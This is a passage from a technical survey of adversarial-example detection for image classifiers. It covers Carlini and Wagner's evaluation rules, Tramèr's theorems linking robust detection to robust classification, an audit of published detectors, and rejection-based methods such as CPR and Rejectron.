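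The attack also seems to have been too weak to support such a claim. Across both datasets and all attack types, the adaptive version was easier to detect than the fixed one in 8 of 40 comparisons. On TCL, for instance, the nearest-neighbour AUROC on COCO rose from 0.34 to 0.74 for one attack. Different batch sizes and numbers of neighbours in the two tests might explain some of this. But the attacker could always have used the fixed attack, so in these cases the search for a better one failed. *GeoDetect* also reports that the detector withstood an attack, proposed by Bryniarski and colleagues in 2021, that switches between the two goals.

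### How to test a detector

Carlini and Wagner ended their 2017 paper with rules for evaluating detectors, and noted that most of the papers they examined followed none of them. They recommended testing against the strongest known attacks, because detectors that catch weak attacks often miss strong ones. The gradient-sign attack is acceptable as a first check but not as the only one, because its inventors designed it to show how linear neural networks are, not to be a strong attack.

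They also ask researchers to show that an attacker who knows about the detector can't evade it. Testing this requires an objective that is low only when the classifier is wrong and the detector accepts the image, and that varies smoothly enough for a gradient search to work. Attacking with the most obvious objective often makes a detector look more robust than it is, as happened with dropout.

No list of failed attacks can prove that a detector is robust, so researchers also need ways to recognise when an attack has missed adversarial examples that exist. An adaptive attack should do at least as well as a fixed one, and a larger budget should never make an attack less successful. With no limit on the size of the change, the attack should nearly always succeed, because the attacker could replace the image with a natural photograph of another class. An attack that fails any of these checks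 is faulty. Trying a range of weights, as Gursoy and Mansard did, is an easy way to avoid one common mistake.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a detector is useful. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flags a clean image, but worthless if it catches most attacks and also flags many clean images. They recommend reporting at least the share of attacks detected at a false positive rate of 1%. AUROC doesn't measure whether the attacked images fooled the classifier, so a more direct measure for a defender is the share of images that are both mislabelled and undetected at a stated false positive rate.

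Researchers should also test a detector on more than one dataset, including at least one harder than MNIST, and compare it with a good undefended network. The component-based methods show why both conditions are needed. Researchers can also check what a claimed result would imply for classification, since a sufficiently good detector could be turned into a robust classifier.

Finally, Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to release their code. They couldn't get code for seven of the ten detectors they tested, even after contacting the researchers, and had to rebuild those before attacking them. Releasing code makes outside tests easier, and these matter because in each of the rounds between 2017 and 2021, a detector that looked good in its proposers' tests failed when other people attacked it. The adaptive tests of TriScore and GeoDetect are both the proposers' own, but they don't deserve equal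 trust. When proposers break their own detector, the adversarial examples they find prove that it can be evaded, but a failed attack may only mean that they didn't look hard enough.

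## Is detecting adversarial examples easier than classifying them correctly?

Detecting adversarial examples is closer in difficulty to classifying them correctly than it seems, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an image, while a classifier also has to work out the correct label. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that withstands every attack within a budget ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack within ε/2, although the classifier may be far too slow to use. For the usual ways of measuring distance, a classifier that withstands every attack within ε/2 can also be turned into a detector that withstands every attack within ε.

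If a CIFAR-10 detector reaches 90% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255, counting rejected attacks as successes, then a classifier can reach 90% at 4/255, ignoring computing time. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255, so most researchers would have doubted a claim of 90%. The claim about the detector deserves just as much doubt, although it was harder to judge because detectors had no long-standing baseline.

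### Robust risk with and without a reject option

Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as a single system f that either labels an input x or rejects it, with rejection written as f(x) = ⊥. In the theorems below, "detector" means this whole system.

The risk of a system is the share of clean inputs that it fails to label correctly. The robust risk of an ordinary classifier at budget ε is the share of inputs x, with correct label y, for which

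f(x̂) ≠ y for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

Here d is the chosen distance. Mistakes on clean inputs count too, because x̂ can be x itself. For a detector, the robust risk with detection is the share of inputs for which

f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) is neither y nor ⊥ for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

Robust accuracy is 1 minus the robust risk, and robust accuracy with detection is 1 minus the robust risk with detection. A detector can reject any perturbed image without penalty, even one that the classifier would have labelled correctly. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a detector that rejects every image has a risk of 100%.

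### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose a detector has risk α and robust risk with detection β at budget ε. Tramèr's first theorem states that one can build from it a classifier with risk at most α and robust risk at most β at budget ε/2. The classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that input.
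3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

Suppose inputs are single numbers, and clean examples are always 0 for class A and 10 for class B. A detector accepts numbers from −1 to 1 as A and numbers from 9 to 11 as B, and rejects everything else. With a budget of ε = 8, an attacker can move a 0 anywhere from −8 to 8 and a 10 anywhere from 2 to 18. Neither range reaches the interval that the detector accepts as the other class, so the detector's robust risk with detection is zero.

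The new classifier should withstand changes of up to 4. If an attacker moves a 0 to 4, the detector rejects it, and the classifier searches from 0 to 8. The only accepted numbers in that range are those from 0 to 1, so the classifier outputs A. If the attacker moves a 10 to 6, the classifier searches from 2 to 10 and finds accepted numbers only from class B. A search radius of 6 would be too large, because a search around 4 would run from −2 to 10 and find both classes.

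The proof shows that whenever the classifier fails on an input, the detector fails on it too. Take an input x with label y, and suppose that some x̂ within ε/2 of x makes the classifier output a wrong label. This can happen in only three ways:

- The detector itself gave x̂ the wrong label. Since x̂ is within ε of x, the detector isn't robust on x.
- The detector rejected x̂, and the search found an accepted input x′ with the wrong label. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The detector therefore mislabels an input within ε of x.
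- The search found nothing. But x is itself within ε/2 of x̂, so the detector must have rejected the clean input x, which counts as an error.

The classifier's robust risk at ε/2 therefore can't exceed the detector's robust risk at ε. Its clean risk can't exceed the detector's either, because the classifier copies every label the detector gives. If the search finds several accepted inputs, it can use any of them, because a detector that is robust on x gives them all the label y.

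Tramèr compares detecting and classifying adversarial examples to detecting and correcting errors in a code. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 00000 and 1 as 11111, and noise flips some of the bits. The receiver can detect up to four flips, because it takes five to turn one codeword into the other. The receiver can correct up to two flips by choosing the nearest codeword, so 01100 becomes 00000. In general, a code that can detect some number of errors can correct half as many. Clean images correspond to codewords and perturbations to noise, but engineers can't choose to place natural images far apart as they can with codewords.

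Halving the budget isn't just a weakness of the construction. In the example, an attacker with a budget of 5 can move both a 0 and a 10 to 5, and no classifier can label both correctly, but a detector can reject 5. The same happens with MNIST digits. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every digit into the same grey square, which a detector can reject but a classifier can only label by guessing.

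The proof doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it also covers novelty detectors placed in front of a classifier. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), a paper about copying other people's models, uses this to argue that anyone with labels who can robustly recognise out-of-distribution inputs can already classify robustly. The labels are essential, because knowing that 1 and 9 are both familiar numbers would not tell the classifier which of them is an A.

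### Turning a classifier into a detector

Tramèr's second theorem converts a classifier with robust risk β at ε/2 into a detector whose robust risk with detection at ε is at most β. The detector runs the classifier on an input x̂, then searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x̂. Otherwise, it outputs the classifier's label for x̂.

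In the number example, suppose a classifier labels everything below 5 as A and the rest as B. It withstands changes of up to 4. The detector built from it accepts numbers below 1 as A and numbers from 9 upwards as B, and rejects everything in between. This detector is almost the same as the earlier one, but it also accepts −100 as an A. It would be a very poor novelty detector because it rejects inputs that are close to the class boundary rather than inputs that are unlike the training data.

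To see why the detector is robust, suppose it accepts some x̂ within ε of x with a wrong label. The classifier must then give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x̂. This includes the midpoint between x and x̂, which is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier isn't robust on x. If the detector instead rejects or mislabels the clean input x, the classifier must mislabel something within ε/2 of x.

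Tramèr states this theorem for any metric, but the proof requires the midpoint to exist. Under the L2 and L∞ distances, the average of two images is halfway between them, but there may be no midpoint if distance is the number of changed pixels. With a budget of one pixel, ε/2 is half a pixel, so the only image within ε/2 of x̂ is x̂ itself. The search never finds a different label, so the detector never rejects anything and misses every successful one-pixel attack. The first theorem doesn't have this problem because its proof needs only the triangle inequality.

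Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, define the missing condition. A set of allowed perturbations has a "half" if two steps from some smaller set reach exactly what one step from the full set reaches. For an L2 budget of 1, the half is an L2 budget of 0.5. They also use the second construction in a learner that sees the whole unlabelled test batch before labelling any of it. It reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with rejection, compared with the 66.6% they cite for the best earlier classifier.

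The second construction lowers clean accuracy, unlike the first. The detector accepts a clean image only if the classifier's label is constant around it, so the detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. For example, a classifier with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy at 8/255 would become a detector with 75.3% robust accuracy at 16/255. Its clean accuracy would also be 75.3%, because it would reject about 18% of clean images even though the classifier labels them correctly.

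Certified classifiers make this construction practical. A certified classifier comes with a method for proving that its label is the same for every input within some distance of an image. A detector can use this proof instead of the search and reject every image for which the proof fails. It will reject more clean images than the slow version, since a proof can fail even when the label is constant.

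Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, consider Tramèr's construction too expensive to deploy and propose a faster detector. They use the margin between the two largest logits. If a change to the image can never change the logits by more than L times as much (L is called the Lipschitz constant), then a successful attack δ must satisfy

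margin of x + margin of x̂ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖

A successful attack with a small budget therefore leaves a small margin, which a detector can flag. If L is 10 and the L2 budget is 0.5, the right-hand side is about 7.1. A detector that flags every image with a margin up to 7.1 catches every successful attack, but it also flags the clean cat from earlier, whose margin is 3.

The provable value of L for an ordinary network is so large that a detector based on it would flag nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate L separately around each image, so only some detections are provable. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors caught every attack they tried within the budget, and between 62% and 82% of those detections were provable.

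At an L2 budget of 0.5, one of the detectors falsely flagged 93.6% of clean images. Adversarially training the network reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. This fits Tramèr's theorems well, because the detector became useful only when the classifier behind it became more robust.

### Data, computation and a corollary to correct

Both constructions use the original system as it is and change only how each input is processed. They need no extra training data, so robust detection at ε and robust classification at ε/2 require the same amount of data. But they need far more computation for each input. With a budget of 4/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine values in an ordinary image file, so an exhaustive search would have to cover about 10^2931 candidates. A gradient search is much faster but may miss the accepted image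 that the theorem relies on.

If slow classifiers are easier to make robust than fast ones, then a very good detector wouldn't imply anything surprising under the first theorem. Tramèr argues that slow classifiers probably aren't easier to make robust, because robustness seems to be limited by data rather than computation. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for a synthetic task with Gaussian data, robust classifiers need more data than standard ones, however much computation is available. They also found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is in generalising to new ones.

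Later results support the importance of data. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), trained transformers on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 photographs and images from a diffusion model. Robust accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack at 8/255 was 56.9% with photographs alone and 73.8% when 90% of the training images were generated. More computation during training also helped. A larger network trained for five times as many epochs reached 74.97% against AutoAttack, compared with 71.31% for the baseline. However, the classifier in Tramèr's theorem gets extra computation only after training.

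There is some evidence that computation at that stage can help too, though it comes from generative tasks, in which an input can have many valid answers, rather than from image classifiers. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) use cryptographic assumptions to construct generative tasks where a defender who computes further after seeing the input is provably stronger than any defender who must publish a fixed model in advance.

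The same line of work suggests that generative tasks differ from classification. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) treats producing a correct answer and checking one as equivalent for classification, because there are so few possible answers. It reports that for some generative tasks, detecting adversarial examples is provably harder than using extra computing time to answer them correctly. Applying Tramèr's "nearly as hard" claim to language models therefore needs further argument.

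The first theorem also extends known limits on classifiers to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) proved that, for certain tasks, any classifier with a low enough clean risk must have a robust risk of at least β at some budget ε. Tramèr concludes that detectors face the same limit at a budget of ε/2, but the budget should be 2ε. If a detector had a robust risk below β at 2ε, the first construction would turn it into a classifier with a robust risk below β at ε, which is impossible.

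The number example confirms the correction. Every classifier fails on at least one class at a budget of 5, because an attacker can move both 0 and 10 to 5. The corrected corollary implies that every detector fails at a budget of 10, which is true because an attacker can turn a 0 into a genuine 10. The printed version would imply that every detector fails at 2.5, but the detector in the example withstands a budget of 8.

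Lower bounds on the number of training images a robust classifier needs carry over to detectors in the same way. Lower bounds on computing time alone don't, because a theorem that rules out fast classifiers still allows slow ones.

### An audit of 14 detectors

Tramèr used the first theorem to check what 14 published detectors implied about classification. Few of the original papers reported robust accuracy with detection, so he estimated it from their other results:

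robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + miss rate + clean error)

Each of the three terms covers one way the system can fail on an image. The detector may flag the clean version or miss the attacked version, or the classifier may mislabel the clean version. The bound adds the terms as if no image failed in more than one way, so the true figure can be higher than the bound but not lower.

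For example, Raghuram and colleagues' detector, which combines p-values from the layers of the network, missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 4, with a false positive rate of at most 20%. The classifier mislabelled 5% of clean images, so the bound implies a slow classifier with a robust accuracy of 1 − (0.20 + 0.19 + 0.05) = 56% at a budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at that budget.

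The table lists 13 of his 16 comparisons. Besides the detectors already described, it includes work by Yin, Kolouri and Rohde (2020) and five 2019 papers by Miller, Wang and Kesidis; Ma and Liu; Li, Bradshaw and Sharma; Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann; and Jha and colleagues.

| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Robust accuracy with detection at ε, at least | Best classifier at ε/2 in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
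| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues (LID) | MNIST | L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST | L2 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
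| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis) | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier better than the state of the art. The exceptions were the detectors by Roth et al. and Jha et al., but passing this check doesn't show that a detector works. Tramèr, Carlini and others had already defeated the Roth et al. detector with an adaptive attack in 2020.

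Raghuram and colleagues' result on MNIST is suspicious even without the theorem. The budget of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget can usually replace a 4 with a genuine 9, which a detector should accept. The adaptive attack in their tests must have failed to find such images.

The audit is somewhat unfair to detectors whose proposers tested them only against fixed attacks. Tramèr treats those results as estimates of performance against the worst possible attack, which isn't always what the proposers claimed. Lee and colleagues' figure of 81%, for instance, comes from fixed attacks. In such cases, the comparison mainly shows that the test was too weak to support any conclusion about robustness. Consistent with this, Carlini and Wagner and others later defeated many of these detectors.

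### Which comparisons still hold in 2026

Classifiers have improved since the audit, so some detectors' results may no longer exceed what classifiers can do. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, tests each model with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists RobustBench's 98 CIFAR-10 models for an L∞ budget of 8/255. The most robust one labels 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked images correctly. It uses the method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which blocks small variations of a trained network's features around their average values. Wu and colleagues' best transformer is close behind, at 74.97% on attacked images.

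Robust accuracy can only fall as the perturbation budget grows, so none of the ranked classifiers can exceed 75.28% at a budget larger than 8/255. Lee and colleagues' result implies 81% at 10/255, and Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's implies 80% at 13/255, both still above that limit.

The same argument applies to Yin and colleagues, whose result implies 90% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.85. Wu and colleagues reported 86.06% at a budget of 0.5, above the 84.97% that led RobustBench at the time, and their network must do worse at 0.85. So the accuracy implied by Yin and colleagues' result probably still exceeds the state of the art.

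Ma and Liu's result is harder to judge. It implies 96% accuracy at 2/255, and no ranked model for 8/255 exceeds 95.23% even on clean images. But networks trained for weaker attacks lose less clean accuracy, and Wu and colleagues' network for L2 attacks labels 97.00% of clean images correctly. An L∞ change of 2/255 has an L2 length of at most 0.43, so this network should also reach at least 86% at 2/255. It probably doesn't reach 96%, but its clean accuracy doesn't rule that out.

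The remaining CIFAR-10 comparisons need rankings for L2 budgets between 1.35 and 2, which RobustBench doesn't have. Raghuram and colleagues found a gap of 46 percentage points, which would take a very large improvement to close. Feinman and colleagues found a gap of only 7 points, which newer classifiers may well have closed.

The ImageNet comparisons are the most dated because Tramèr used classifiers from 2019, the best of which reached 55% at 1/255. The 30 ImageNet models that Bunzel lists average 46.69% at 4/255, a budget four times as large. Roth and colleagues' result is still within what classifiers can do.

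### How much the factor of two is worth

Doubling the budget can greatly reduce accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a fast form of adversarial training reached 76% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, 62% at 4/255 and 42% at 8/255. If the 62% figure at 4/255 is accurate, the second theorem gives a slow detector with 62% at 8/255, which is 20 points better than the classifier for that budget. The reject option can therefore improve accuracy a lot in principle, even though it doesn't make the problem fundamentally easier.

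Certified systems allow a more reliable comparison because their accuracy under attack is proven, not inferred from failed attacks. Tramèr compared a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) with a certified classifier from 2020, both on CIFAR-10 against L∞ attacks.

| Detector's budget | Certified detector | Classifier's budget | Certified classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
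| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

The detector does almost exactly as well as the classifier does at half the perturbation budget, as the theorems would suggest. At the same budget of 8/255, the reject option raised the result by only four percentage points, from 33% to 37%. The detector also runs fast enough to use, unlike the one in Tramèr's construction.

This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from two pairs of numbers, and the theorems don't require it. A slow certified classifier could plausibly be much better than a fast one, because with unlimited time one could certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the budget. So it would not be very surprising if a certified detector did better than the best certified classifier at half the budget.

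### When a detector beats the bound

Tramèr's argument doesn't prove that the 12 detectors fail. A detector that implies a much better classifier than any known one may be a real advance, in which case the theorem makes it an advance in classification too. Tramèr asks only that people who propose such detectors say this explicitly and accept the scrutiny the claim would attract. He cites computer scientist Scott Aaronson's rule of thumb that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is suspect if the method also seems to yield something much stronger that its authors never discuss.

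Classifiers still have room to improve. Bartoldson et al., in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. They predict that robust accuracy will grow slowly with scale and then level off at about 90%. They estimate that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer match their original labels.

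If no classifier can exceed 90% at 8/255, then by the first theorem no detector, however slow, can exceed 90% at 16/255, and any claim to have done so would be wrong. But the 90% figure is extrapolated and has not been proven. It doesn't rule out the results of Lee and colleagues or of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, which are below 90%.

The size of the implied improvements is a better reason for doubt. Wu and colleagues gained 3.9 points over the previous best classifier at 8/255, using 50 million generated images and a large transformer. Lee and colleagues' detector, which fits a Gaussian to the features of an ordinary network, would imply a gain of 22 points over the best classifier in Tramèr's audit. It is much more likely that a better attack would defeat this detector than that such a simple method found something years of adversarial training had missed.

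## When can refusing to answer still help?

Tramèr's theorems describe a system that receives one image at a time, either a clean picture of a known class or a slightly changed copy of one. Refusing a clean picture counts as a mistake, but refusing a changed copy does not. The classifier in the first theorem has unlimited time to answer. Many real systems differ from this setup in at least one respect, and some of the differences give systems with a refusal option an advantage over ordinary classifiers.

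### Speed and distance

The first theorem turns a detector into a classifier by searching for a nearby image that the detector accepts. Nobody knows a fast way to do this search reliably for a neural network, so there may be tasks that have a fast robust detector but no fast robust classifier.

With some error-correcting codes, detecting a damaged message is fast but classifying it is slow. Suppose that a long string of bits is a codeword if it obeys a set of randomly chosen rules, such as "bits 3, 8 and 20 contain an even number of ones", and that each codeword is its own class. A receiver can quickly find out whether noise has damaged a message by checking the rules. To repair and classify the message, the receiver has to find the nearest codeword, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for long codes of this kind.

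Because of this gap, proofs that robust classification needs too much computation don't carry over to detectors. Tramèr cites Bubeck and colleagues (2018) and Garg and colleagues (2020), who constructed tasks for which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. A fast robust detector for one of these tasks would imply only that a slow robust classifier exists, which wouldn't contradict the proofs.

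Tramèr calls these tasks "unnatural" and presumes that human vision withstands small changes to photographs. If it does, some fast process can label perturbed photographs correctly. The training results described earlier also suggest that robustness on photographs depends more on data than on computation. A fast detector might still outperform every fast classifier on photographs, but there is no particular reason to expect it.

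A more dependable advantage is that a detector can withstand changes up to twice as large as a classifier can. In the number example, with clean examples at 0 and 10, changes of 5 defeat every classifier, but a detector can withstand any change smaller than 10. Refusing therefore helps most against attackers whose changes are too large for a classifier to withstand but too small to turn an image into a genuine member of another class.

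### What a refusal costs

Under Tramèr's definition, a detector can refuse any changed image without penalty, however small the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that this gives high scores to systems that refuse far too much. Their example is CCAT, a 2020 training method that makes a network less confident on attacked images so that a confidence threshold can reject them. On MNIST digits with L∞ changes of up to 0.4, CCAT refused only 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%. But for 99.3% of the digits, some change of at most 0.02 was enough to make it refuse. If a self-driving car refuses a speed-limit sign because of such a small change, a person has to step in and adjust the speed.

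Chen and colleagues therefore give each refusal a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 is the penalty for a mistake. The penalty never rises as the change to the image gets larger. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the change is at most a fraction a of the budget ε, and 0 if the change is larger. Setting a = 0 gives Tramèr's measure, and setting a = 1 gives the ordinary robust risk, where every refusal is an error. A smoother version gives a penalty of (1 − r/ε)ᵗ for refusing an image changed by r. With t = 2, the penalty for refusing an image changed by a quarter of the budget is 0.56.

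Their theorem covers tasks with two classes. Take any classifier, and refuse every input that lies within a distance s·ε of an input with a different label. The robust risk of this new system, with refusals charged up to a·ε, is no higher than the classifier's ordinary robust risk at a budget of

max(a + s, 1 − s) · ε

With a = 0 and s = 1/2, the effective budget is ε/2, as in Tramèr's second theorem.

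Suppose the classifier in the number example labels everything below 5 as A and the rest as B, and the attacker's budget is 6. The attacker can move a 0 to 6, so the classifier alone fails. With s = 1/4, the new system refuses numbers within 1.5 of the cutoff, roughly from 3.5 to 6.5. It answers correctly after any change of up to 3, and it refuses the 6. A system with Tramèr's margin of half the budget would refuse everything from 2 to 8.

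The best choice of s is (1 − a)/2, which makes the effective budget (1 + a)·ε/2. Refusing halves the effective budget if refusing a changed image never counts as a mistake, reduces it by a quarter if refusing counts as a mistake only for changes of up to half the budget, and gains nothing if it always counts as a mistake. Chen and colleagues prove that no system can do better than this on all data. For example, suppose the budget is 8 and the system has to answer correctly after changes of up to 4. It must label 4 as A, because an attacker could have moved a 0 there. But the attacker could also have moved a 10 there, and then A is wrong.

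Chen and colleagues' practical method, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), uses a few steps of PGD instead of an exact search. Starting from the input, it looks for a nearby image that the network labels differently and refuses to answer if it finds one. On CIFAR-10 it takes ten steps and searches within 1.4/255, about a sixth of the usual budget of 8/255. They chose this radius so that the system refuses about 5% of the clean images that the network labels correctly (1% on MNIST).

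The table gives the share of test images on which an attacker could cause either a mistake or a refusal penalized as heavily as a mistake. It compares CPR with CCAT and with confidence thresholds, on networks trained with standard adversarial training or with a variant called TRADES. Training used perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST, so the MNIST attacks are stronger than any used in training.

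| System | CIFAR-10, 8/255, only clean refusals cost | CIFAR-10, 8/255, refusals cost up to 10% of the budget | MNIST, 0.4, only clean refusals cost | MNIST, 0.4, refusals cost up to 10% of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| CCAT | 72.3% | 100% | 24.5% | 100% |
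| Adversarial training, CPR | 43.3% | 43.3% | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| TRADES, CPR | 42.9% | 42.9% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

CPR's advantage is large on MNIST and modest on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, the loss that penalizes refusals only on clean inputs was 78.1% for the better CPR system and 84.9% for the best alternative. CPR did worse than several alternatives in one setting, MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the smooth penalty and t = 2, because it refused heavily changed digits that the other networks could label.

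These results are more credible than most detector results because Chen and colleagues attacked each system with its defence in mind. They searched for small changes that CPR would refuse and larger changes that it would accept and mislabel, and they counted an image as lost if any attack succeeded. On the SVHN house numbers, AutoAttack left the adversarially trained CPR system with 64.2% of images safe, while their best single attack left only 56.7%. The results also pass Tramèr's plausibility check. About 90% robust accuracy on MNIST against perturbations of size 0.4 implies a slow classifier with about 90% at size 0.2, which ordinary adversarial training already achieves.

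CPR protects much less against attackers who only want to stop the system from answering. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained version answered correctly under every change within 8/255 for at most 44.4% of images. For at least another 12%, an attacker couldn't cause a mistake but could force a refusal. CPR also needs ten extra forward and backward passes through the network for each image. Its 57% on CIFAR-10 was below the 67% or so that the best ordinary classifiers, which never refuse, already reached when Chen and colleagues wrote. The best one now reaches 75.28%. Engineers can add CPR to any classifier, so it might improve these stronger ones too.

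Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from a refusal can depend on the image as well as on the size of the change. For a car, refusing to classify a parking sign is less harmful than refusing to classify a stop sign.

Refusing a clean image can also do less harm than mislabelling it, which weakens the link between detection and classification. If we don't count clean refusals as errors, Tramèr's proof fails in the case where the search finds no accepted image. The constructed classifier's robust risk at ε/2 can then be as high as the share of images an attacker can get mislabelled plus the share of clean images the detector refuses. A detector that refuses 30% of clean images and never mislabels anything therefore implies only a classifier with 70% robust accuracy, which may be unremarkable. A hospital where a radiologist already checks a third of the scans might still find this detector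 very useful. The margin-based detector by Zhang and colleagues, which still flagged about a third of clean images after adversarial training, would suit this use.

### Inputs with no correct label

The equivalence doesn't apply to novel objects. A photograph of a bicycle is outside the perturbation budget of every animal photograph, so it doesn't affect an animal classifier's robust risk, and refusing it is the only right answer.

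Cheng, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Unified Classification and Rejection*, distinguish refusing an image that belongs to no known class from refusing one that could belong to several. A diagnostic system might need the first kind of refusal for a disease missing from its training data and the second for an unclear scan of a familiar disease. Since softmax leaves no probability for the first kind, Cheng and colleagues instead train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class and combine their logits g₁ to g_K:

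probability of class i = exp(gᵢ) / (1 + exp(g₁) + … + exp(g_K))

The extra 1 leaves some probability for "none of these". Suppose the logits for cat, dog and truck are −3, −4 and −2, so all three classifiers lean towards "no". Softmax gives truck a probability of 0.67. The new formula gives truck 0.11 and "none of these" 0.83.

A "none of these" option helps with novel objects but not, by itself, with adversarial examples. The probability of "none of these" is high exactly when the energy score is high, and an attack that gives one class a large logit lowers both. For the logits 1, 2 and 12 in the earlier PGD attack example, the probability of "none of these" is about 0.000006.

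An attacker can also perturb the bicycle until the system accepts it as an animal, or perturb a deer until the system refuses it. "None of these" is then effectively one more class that can be right or wrong, and the system no longer gains anything by refusing whenever it is unsure.

### Patches

Some attackers change a small area of the image as much as they like, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign. People usually measure the size of such an attack by the number of neighbouring pixels it covers. Tramèr points out that this isn't a true distance, because it violates the triangle inequality. A sticker in the top left corner and another in the bottom right are each small changes, but a single patch containing both would cover almost the whole image.

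The first proof fails for patches. The constructed classifier receives an image with one patch and searches for an accepted image that is one more patch away. That image can differ from the original by two patches in different places, and the detector may be robust to only one. So it is possible, at least in principle, to detect a single patch even when no classifier could label the patched image correctly.

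The advantage doesn't extend much further. The smallest number of fixed-size patches needed to turn one image into another is a true distance, so a detector that withstands any two patches can be turned into a slow classifier that withstands any one patch.

### Seeing the whole test set

A system that receives many images before answering has information that Tramèr's detector lacks. In the earlier interval example, an attacker pushes about 21% of inputs into the stretch between 0.50 and 0.51, where the classifier errs. A batch test would detect this shift but not show which inputs to distrust.

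In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) give a method for deciding which test inputs to refuse, with a guarantee that holds for any test inputs, not just slightly changed ones. The system first trains a classifier on n labelled examples. The attacker, who knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm, can then replace any number of the n test inputs with anything. Finally, the system uses the unlabelled test inputs to decide which to refuse.

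The algorithm, Rejectron, looks for a rule that agrees with the classifier on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It refuses every input on which the two disagree, then repeats the search until the remaining disagreements fall below a tolerance τ.

Suppose the true rule is "B from 0.51 upwards", but the classifier learned "B from 0.50 upwards" because no training example fell between 0.49 and 0.52. A rule with its cutoff at 0.52 fits the training examples equally well and disagrees with the classifier on the 21% of test inputs that the attacker moved. The algorithm refuses inputs between 0.50 and 0.52, which include only about 2% of clean inputs. If the batch contained just one input in that interval, the algorithm might accept and mislabel it, but one mistake is within the tolerance.

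The classifier is wrong on at most a share τ of the accepted inputs because the true rule is one of the rules the algorithm considers. If the classifier were wrong on more, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs and the algorithm wouldn't have stopped. The algorithm also rarely refuses clean test inputs, because they come from the same source as the training examples, which it never refuses.

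With probability 1 − p, the share of test inputs that the system mislabels and the share of the original clean inputs that it would refuse are both at most

τ = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/p)

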